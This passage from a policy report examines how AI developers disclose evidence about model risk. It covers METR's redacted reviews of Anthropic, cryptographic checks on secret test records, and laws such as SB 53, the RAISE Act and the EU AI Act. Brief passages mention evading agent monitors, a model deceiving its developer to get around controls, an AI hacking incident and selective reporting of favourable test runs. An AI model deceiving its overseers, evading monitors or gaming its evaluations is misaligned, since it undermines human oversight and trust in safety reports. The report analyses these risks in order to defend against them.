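| Information | Non-public evidence from each company | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Period | February 16 to March 16 | Not stated | August 12 to October 29 |
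| Company's rights | To approve the release of non-public evidence | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| Effect of redactions | None important, except where the report notes them | None made | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but didn't use it. It had less power over the November assessment, yet removed a great deal from it. Much of the difference is probably because the October review discussed arguments that Anthropic had already written up, while the November assessment drew on measurements that rivals would want.

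A summary can also be incomplete for a legitimate reason. METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. It could still say that every redaction important to its conclusions was listed in the table or described elsewhere in the text. A good summary should state whether the reviewer considers each redaction justified, since a reviewer may agree that the evidence mattered without agreeing that it had to stay secret.

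### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers can lose when a company shortens a claim. According to Brinsa, the public version states that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

The private version, which METR read, was much less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from this version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

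The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above 2. This matters because doubling the rate of progress can be enough to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In the disclosure's terms, the public wording suggested "ruled out" when the private evidence supported only "not ruled out".

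METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly crossed. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so the two views are consistent.

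Anthropic could have written, "Our best estimate is slightly below 2, but the true figure may be higher." It's hard to see how that would have helped a competitor. The case for redacting the measurements behind the estimate is much stronger than the case for redacting the uncertainty around it.

To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the comparison, although it could have redacted the private wording. By early November the company had changed its language too. Cotra reports that it told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2, so the index alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic had.

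### Should the evidence itself be public?

Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She objects to the growing talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because she thinks most of those claims are too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She therefore argues that reviewers should spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence, as scientists do.

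Readers would still have to trust that a reviewer isn't lying. Cotra's aim is that they shouldn't also have to trust the reviewer's judgment on hard scientific questions. She expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Competitors find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, and mostly learn from what others publish.
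- Scientists outside the companies could join the discussion about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but gain less than employees do from moving fast.
- Other people could judge the reviewers. If reviewers published only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly one and few people would notice.

Cotra accepts that reviewers can't publish everything. METR's report on its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of the report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

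Anthropic's arrangement with METR in the autumn followed a different principle, in which a reviewer sees very sensitive evidence and the public gets mainly the conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason for limiting what the public saw was the risk of accelerating other developers. Brundage and co-authors argue for such reviews more generally, on the grounds that public transparency alone isn't enough when many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Such reviews also have a practical advantage, because a company that had to publish everything a reviewer saw would probably show the reviewer much less.

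Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence carries particular weight on this subject. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry on September 12 to slow the improvement of AI models. If the redacted evidence showed which methods had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could have sped up that improvement instead. Keeping it secret would also have protected Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the decision.

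Cotra's argument is most persuasive for evidence about safeguards. If one company finds a better way to monitor its agents, the public gains when others copy it, provided that the published details don't help anyone evade the monitors. Her first benefit becomes a drawback when the evidence explains how to build more capable models faster. Her third benefit applies to both kinds of evidence. In the November assessment, for example, METR's estimates varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

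One solution would be to let a second team see the sealed evidence without telling it what the first had concluded. If the two agreed, readers would have less reason to worry about one organization's judgment. If they disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without seeing it. This would take more of the company's staff time and expose its secrets to more people, so it makes sense only for conclusions as important as this one. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

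### Payment, access and the reviewer's independence

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't urgently need a company's money. However, it acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis.

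Reviewers' dependence on companies for access is more serious. They can't check secret evidence unless companies let them in, and METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. This can matter even if a company never threatens anyone, because it can invite a more agreeable reviewer next time.

People also move between reviewers and companies. One member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a reasonable response, but the problem will recur in a field with so few qualified people. A rule against starting job talks with a company during a review, or for some months afterwards, would be simple to apply.

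METR's record is some evidence against capture. It published its criticism of the February report, revealed that it had worked under a veto in October, and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted in November. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for evidence to support a view it already held.

However, it isn't obvious which way a reviewer might be biased. People usually suspect reviewers of making a company look safer than it is, but a finding that alarms safety researchers could also help the company. Anthropic invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. A reviewer should therefore disclose who proposed the study and whether the company has a major sale or release coming up.

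Reviewers also have to keep the evidence safe. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. Neither incident was serious, but a reviewer that holds secrets from four or five frontier developers is an attractive target, and it probably has fewer security staff than the companies it reviews.

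A company can reduce this danger by having reviewers read the most sensitive records on its own computers and take away only their notes. Nobody could then steal the records from the reviewers. But the company could see which files the reviewers opened and how long they spent on each, and might work out what they suspected before they finished.

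## Using cryptography to check secret evidence

A reviewer who reads secret records on a company's own computers has to trust that the company hasn't edited them. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with checks that anyone can repeat, including people who never see the records. Four tools could support the disclosure.

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A document released later is the one the developer had earlier | Whether the document is true or complete |
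| Trusted hardware | A given program ran on a given model and produced a given record | Whether the program was a good test, and whether the chip is secure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The result of a calculation on secret data is correct | Whether it was the right calculation to do |
| Proof of inference | The weights behind a published fingerprint produced an answer | What else those weights can do, and which safeguards were on |

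### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from a good hash, or to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret document today and the document later, and readers can check that the two match.

This fails if the message is easy to guess. Suppose a developer rates models Low, Medium, High or Critical for biological risk, and doesn't yet want to announce the class of an unreleased model. If it published the hash of the word "High", a reader could hash all four words and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a random value:

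1. It writes the message, m, and picks a long random number, r.
2. It publishes the commitment c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function applied to both together.
3. Later, it publishes m and r.
4. Anyone can recompute H(m, r) and compare it with c.

If r is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer making a billion billion guesses a second would need about 43 trillion years to try every value with each of the four classes.

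The developer could still cheat by publishing four commitments, one for each class, and later opening the most convenient one. Each commitment therefore needs a public label giving the snapshot and the domain. The developer should publish only one commitment per label and account for any that it never opens.

The fingerprints Anthropic posted for Mythos Preview's unpatched flaws were hashes. Carlini and colleagues hashed reports on several flaws and exploits, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. They don't mention adding random values, but nobody is likely to guess a detailed technical report word for word. They also acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files "could be empty".

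Anthropic now does this on a larger scale. By November 2, its public ledger of flaws in open-source software held 7,349 commitments. Anthropic first publishes only the hash and a date, adds the severity after telling the software's maintainer, and names the project when the disclosure period closes. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list. A developer could keep its log of withheld claims the same way.

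The ledger has two weaknesses. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash, so proving a date requires a copy that someone else saved at the time. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so readers can't use it to discover findings the company never entered.

### Attested tests

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, with a key that the manufacturer built in. For a capability test, the developer would load the weights, the questions and the grading program. The attestation would include hashes of all three and of the resulting transcript and score. A reviewer who had seen the questions in confidence could then confirm that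 the published score came from those questions and not an easier set.

An attestation could cover safeguards too. In its research on confidential inference, Anthropic suggests that its secure loading software might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before a model could run. A similar check could show whether a filter was on during a test, which would help readers tell a test of Fable from a test of Mythos.

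Attestation would require readers to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. It depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, attestation is available now, but the protection Nvidia claims for its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks are a greater concern for safety tests than for ordinary cloud computing, because the company under review may have the chips in its own building.

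### Proofs about hidden weights

A zero-knowledge proof works without a special chip. The developer commits to its secret data, turns the calculation into a large set of equations, and answers random checks on them. A wrong step would almost certainly make some checks fail, but the answers reveal nothing else about the data.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) applied this to test scores. It showed how a developer could prove that a model with hidden weights had reached a stated score, and how users could later check that they were getting the same model. The demonstrations used small models because the proofs took a lot of computing power. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference (running the model to get an answer) and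 infeasible for large models.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. At present, a customer can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or whether an attacker has tampered with the reply. With FlashProve, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each answer. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters.

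*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second when it handles requests in batches of 24. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives only 17 tokens a second for one request at a time. Even that is much faster than an earlier system, which *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens to prove Maverick's output.

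*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, describes a rival system. Its proofs cover longer texts but don't hide the weights, so they mainly suit open models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active for each token | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
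| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof on a CPU | About 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks how the model chose each word | Only in part | Yes |

The two proving times aren't directly comparable, because each system has a different baseline.

### What FlashProve leaves out

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and that a reply the provider has cut short still passes the check.

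FlashProve also proves the output of a modified model, which uses exact integer arithmetic. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the software and with how many requests the computer handles at once. On two sets of text, the integer version's top choice for the next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Unless a company served the integer version to customers, its proofs would describe a slightly different model from the one they use.

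Song proposes avoiding this by checking random samples of the original floating-point calculation, allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that all k samples miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. When half the work is wrong, ten samples miss it about once in a thousand times. Song uses 315 samples, in three groups of 105, because a dishonest provider could retry a failed proof many times. But the default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the work or half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. Song's main full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

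The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure, but the software needs more checking. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

The biggest benefit for the disclosure would be linking a test to a product. An outside evaluator could record the fingerprint of the weights it tested, and customers could check that their answers came from the same weights. A proof about weights alone couldn't distinguish Fable from Mythos, but it could reveal when Fable had passed a request to an Opus model, because the fingerprint would change.

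### What an authentic record can't show

All four tools can help show that a record is authentic, but none can show that the developer chose a good test, drew out the model's full ability or recorded the runs that went badly.

Suppose a model's score varies by chance and falls below a danger threshold in half of all runs. A developer that ran the test five times would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting at least one score below the threshold. It could publish only that run's attestation, and every hash and signature would be valid.

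To make this harder, the developer could commit to a test plan beforehand, including the number of runs and how it would combine the scores. An outside reviewer could issue a numbered code for each planned run, and each attestation would have to include one. A missing code would show that the developer had skipped or withheld a run. The developer could still practice in secret and choose a plan that it knew would give a low score, so someone with the right expertise has to judge the plan itself.

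### A scheme in three steps

One proposal would combine these tools in three steps. The developer would:

1. Publish an identity hash for each snapshot it deploys, as part of the model's name, and make the model's answers repeatable.
2. Record the tests for its system card inside trusted hardware, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. Deposit a copy of the deployed system with an outside party, to be released on a schedule set in advance.

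Readers could use the identity hash to detect when the weights behind a name had changed. Rerunning a test to check an answer is harder because rounding differences in floating-point arithmetic can change which word the model chooses, and Solberg notes that one different word choice can change everything that follows. Rerunning also requires the weights, so only the developer or a trusted reviewer could do it until the weights are released.

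The second step would add the most to current practice, because outsiders can't confirm that a system card's transcripts are complete or that they came from the model being sold. Trusted hardware would confirm which model produced a transcript, but it would confirm completeness only for the runs the developer chose to do on that hardware.

The last step has the most serious drawbacks. The proposal is to release the deposited system once public models outperform it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then rerun the original tests, but perhaps years after the developer decided to sell the model. People might also discover a new danger in the weights after their release, when nobody could withdraw them. Before the release, the deposited copy would give thieves another target. Splitting the decryption key among five institutions, so that any three could open the copy, would reduce the risk of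 theft and stop the developer from blocking the release on its own.

A more cautious version would deposit only the test records. The developer could release most of them on a fixed date and reserve those that would remain hazardous, such as virus designs, for vetted reviewers. If the developer committed to hashes of all the records at the start, readers could check the released ones and the reviewers could check the rest.

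### What works at frontier scale

Developers can already use hash commitments, which require very little computation even for large models. They can also buy trusted hardware, but no leading developer appears to publish attestations for the tests in its system cards. A large agent test would be difficult to attest because the attestation may have to cover many chips and the outside tools the model uses.

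Proofs of inference work on a very large open model, but not yet as a routine service for frontier models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Until then, a provider could save money by proving only a random sample of its answers. Based on FlashProve's reported figures, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Otherwise, it could run the right model only for those.

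Cryptographic proofs are already practical for short tests. If 2,400 multiple-choice questions each filled FlashProve's 1,024-token window, one H100 could prove the answers for a model like Maverick in about six hours. If each answer were one letter, checking a single token per question would be enough. But anyone checking these proofs would need to see the questions, so if a weapons test were secret, the developer would still have to rely on vetted reviewers.

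## What the law requires developers to publish

The law requires developers to publish some facts about a new model, but far fewer than the disclosure would contain. It doesn't require them to publish hashes or invite outside reviewers. Developers often give the most informative material to officials in confidence. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have rules in force, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has a process for examining models before release, but it keeps the details secret.

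### California's transparency report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53 (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report with:

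- the address of its website, and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else they did to follow their safety frameworks. A system card can contain all of this, so companies that already published long cards probably had to change little.

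A risk is "catastrophic" here only if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer could leave any other danger out of its summary.

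Large developers must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that reworded a threshold in its safety policy, as Anthropic did in May 2026, would have to justify the change if it was material and the policy was the framework the law requires.

A model that only staff use doesn't need a transparency report, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them.

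The 10²⁶ threshold may exclude many of the models the law was meant for, including, by Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. On a plain reading, the law doesn't require transparency reports for those models. Anthropic publishes system cards for its new models anyway, but a company in the same position could legally stop publishing them.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. They mostly can't now, as the wrong estimates for Anthropic's models showed.

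### Redactions and false statements

Under SB 53, a developer can redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Unlike the list in Anthropic's policy, this list is exhaustive. It doesn't mention contracts, so a confidentiality agreement with another company would not justify a redaction unless one of the listed grounds also applied.

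The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows. A heading that read only "[Appendix redacted]" would probably not be enough in a document the law covers. The developer might instead write, "Two pages on weaknesses in our biology filters, which would help people evade them." The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

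These rules come close to the held-back claims field, but they leave two gaps. First, nobody outside the company has to read the unredacted copy, so it is useful mainly if someone investigates later. Second, large developers need to publish only summaries of their assessments, so they can leave out an awkward result without redacting anything or explaining the omission.

The ban on false statements partly closes the second gap. It applies to materially false or misleading claims about a frontier model's catastrophic risks or how the developer handles them. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban should also cover launch announcements and interviews, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

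Vague wording would be hard to punish. For example, Anthropic's statement about research speed, "not yet by a factor of 2", hid the company's uncertainty but matched its best estimate. A court would also first have to decide whether the statement was about catastrophic risk.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

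### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The final text copies California's publication rules almost word for word, including the transparency report, the grounds for redaction, the five-year retention period and the ban on false statements.

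New York is stricter in some other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must explain "in detail" in its framework how it handles each subject. Each violation after the first can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. A company also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

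To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement describes the company, not its models, and lists business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years or when the information changes materially.

The statement could become more useful because the state can ask for more information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules. If that office asked for a list of models with snapshot identifiers, New York would have much of the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

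In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), some duties begin in January 2027, but the audits and the framework rules don't start until January 2028. The auditors will check whether companies comply with the law, so an audit could find that a company followed its framework even if the framework's thresholds were too high or its tests too easy.

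### The European Union's two versions

Most of what European law requires developers to disclose goes to regulators and business customers. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and share essential information with regulators, with companies that build on their models, and with the public. The main public document is a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary includes a versioned model name, the date the model went on the market, and the name of any model the developer modified to make it. These details are closer to the disclosure's identity field than anything in the American laws.

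The Act has further rules for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so these rules may cover Claude models that SB 53 does not.

Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way.

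Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the model's abilities, its versions and how they differ, its expected uses (including in developing other models), and why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable. It also includes test results with samples of the model's answers, and any reports from outside evaluators. Developers can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

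The public gets much less. A developer has to publish a summary of the report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and not if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed under the Code's criteria. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The developer can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to mark what it removed.

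The AI Office could therefore read a model's answers to questions about weapons, while the public might get only a one-paragraph summary. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous evidence, but the Code doesn't require the AI Office to tell the public whether the summary fairly reflects the full report, because it binds developers, not the office. METR's redaction summaries do include such an assessment.

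According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could begin enforcement from August 2, 2026, including by requesting information, accessing models or ordering recalls. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

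Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, but outsiders often can't tell whether they have. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks unclear rules about what counts as a serious incident may be part of the reason.

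### How much of the disclosure the law covers

The table shows what a large developer must provide under each set of rules. The European columns apply to a developer that follows the Code and whose model poses systemic risk.

| Field | California, and New York from January 2027 | EU, to the public | EU, to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Release date, and a new report after a substantial modification | Versioned name, release date and any parent model | Each version and how it differs from the others |
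| Capability class | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | High-level results, if the Code calls for a summary | Detailed assessments, and the reasons for release |
| Access surface | Intended uses and general restrictions | High-level account of safeguards, if the Code calls for a summary | Expected uses, including internal ones |
| Evidence status | How far outside evaluators were involved | Nothing | Test results, sample answers and outside reports |
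| Held-back claims | Description and justification of each redaction | Nothing | Redactions only where national security law requires them |

None of these laws requires developers to tell the public which of their claims outsiders have checked. American law also doesn't require a snapshot identifier. Lawmakers could safely require both, because neither a version number nor a label such as "seen only by the developer" would help an attacker.

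### The federal government's secret framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

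The order does not require developers to publish anything. It rules out using its model-testing provisions to create a mandatory license or approval process. The tests it describes cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology could fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that attackers might target the sensitive information the government collects.

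The White House then decided to keep the framework itself secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also writes that within days of the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI is the government's main civilian body for testing AI. If that is right, the public lost one of its few sources of test results from outside the companies.

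Some federal intervention that summer was compulsory. The government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the restricted rollout lasted two weeks. In August, about 100 organizations had approved early access, but the government had not published how it chose them. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks discovered without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier.

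These events affect the disclosure's access surface. Unless the law forbade it, a developer could report that the government had restricted its model and give the dates and legal authority. Without that information, customers might mistake a government order for a technical failure or a safety decision by the company.

### Publishing the threshold but not the test

De Mooy accepts that the government should examine powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects to keeping the rest of the process secret. She wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director reaches a decision. Before a developer finishes training a model, it should be able to predict whether the government will want to review it.

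She cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the US government has published the technical limits at which its restrictions apply, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

The comparison works well for procedure but less well for the threshold. An engineer can read a key's length from a design but has to test a model to find out how well it can hack. Training compute is the nearest equivalent to key length, but De Mooy acknowledges that it is only a rough screen, because developers can stay below a limit or use little compute to improve a model after the main training run. She would combine a public screen with tests of dangerous abilities. The government could describe those abilities in words, for example "can take control of a fully patched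 computer without human help". Developers would still disagree about borderline cases, but they would know much more than they do now.

De Mooy also wants a firm time limit. The order allows "up to thirty days" but doesn't specify when that period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She proposes letting the developer release the model when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and a right to appeal.

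The public would get annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also hear promptly when the government restricted a model, and on what basis. If the government failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general.

The order gives no reason for classifying the tests, and the administration doesn't appear to have published a detailed case for keeping the whole framework secret. There are good reasons to hide the tests. Publishing them could reveal attacks that US agencies know how to carry out, and developers could train their models to pass them. The order also promises to protect companies' confidential information and intellectual property, which may make them more willing to share their models.

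Those reasons apply much less to a review's length or result. Announcing that the government had restricted a model could draw attackers' attention to it, but customers would notice a shutdown anyway. A more serious objection is that publishing a threshold could help a company stay just below it, though the government could keep the exact test secret and change the threshold as models improve.

Secrecy also makes it hard to use a federal review as evidence. De Mooy suggests that companies may take part partly to be able to say their models completed the review. If the government won't confirm the review or its outcome, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found the model safe, asked for changes or ran out of time. In the disclosure, a claim should count as "confidentially reviewed" only if the government confirms what it examined and concluded.

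### Enforcing SB 53

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in its first eleven months. Companies may have complied, or nobody may have been able to tell when they didn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted the second outcome, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 also omits stronger measures from SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) lists these as mandatory outside audits, testing and certification before launch, and the ability to shut models down.

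The law's narrow definitions also limit enforcement. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident of summer 2026. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, blamed the narrower approach. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behavior materially increases catastrophic risk. A model could break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions.

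*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement laws like SB 53, defends the general approach. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check it. The report concedes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. One of its writers now works at the office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

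From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both reports will combine and anonymize the information, so neither is likely to show whether a particular system card was accurate.

### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration has opposed separate state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts.

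Several proposals for a federal law appeared in 2026:

- On June 3, a frontier developer proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then overriding the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the developer also wanted a stronger CAISI.
- A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). De Mooy notes that it also includes transparency rules, independent audits and security testing.
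- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that this draft would override state laws too.

Congress does not appear to have passed any of them by early December. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The June 3 proposal might preserve California's rules on redactions and false statements, but a federal law that overrode the states without similar rules would leave developers free to cut material from their safety documents without telling anyone.

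## Filling in the disclosure for two released models

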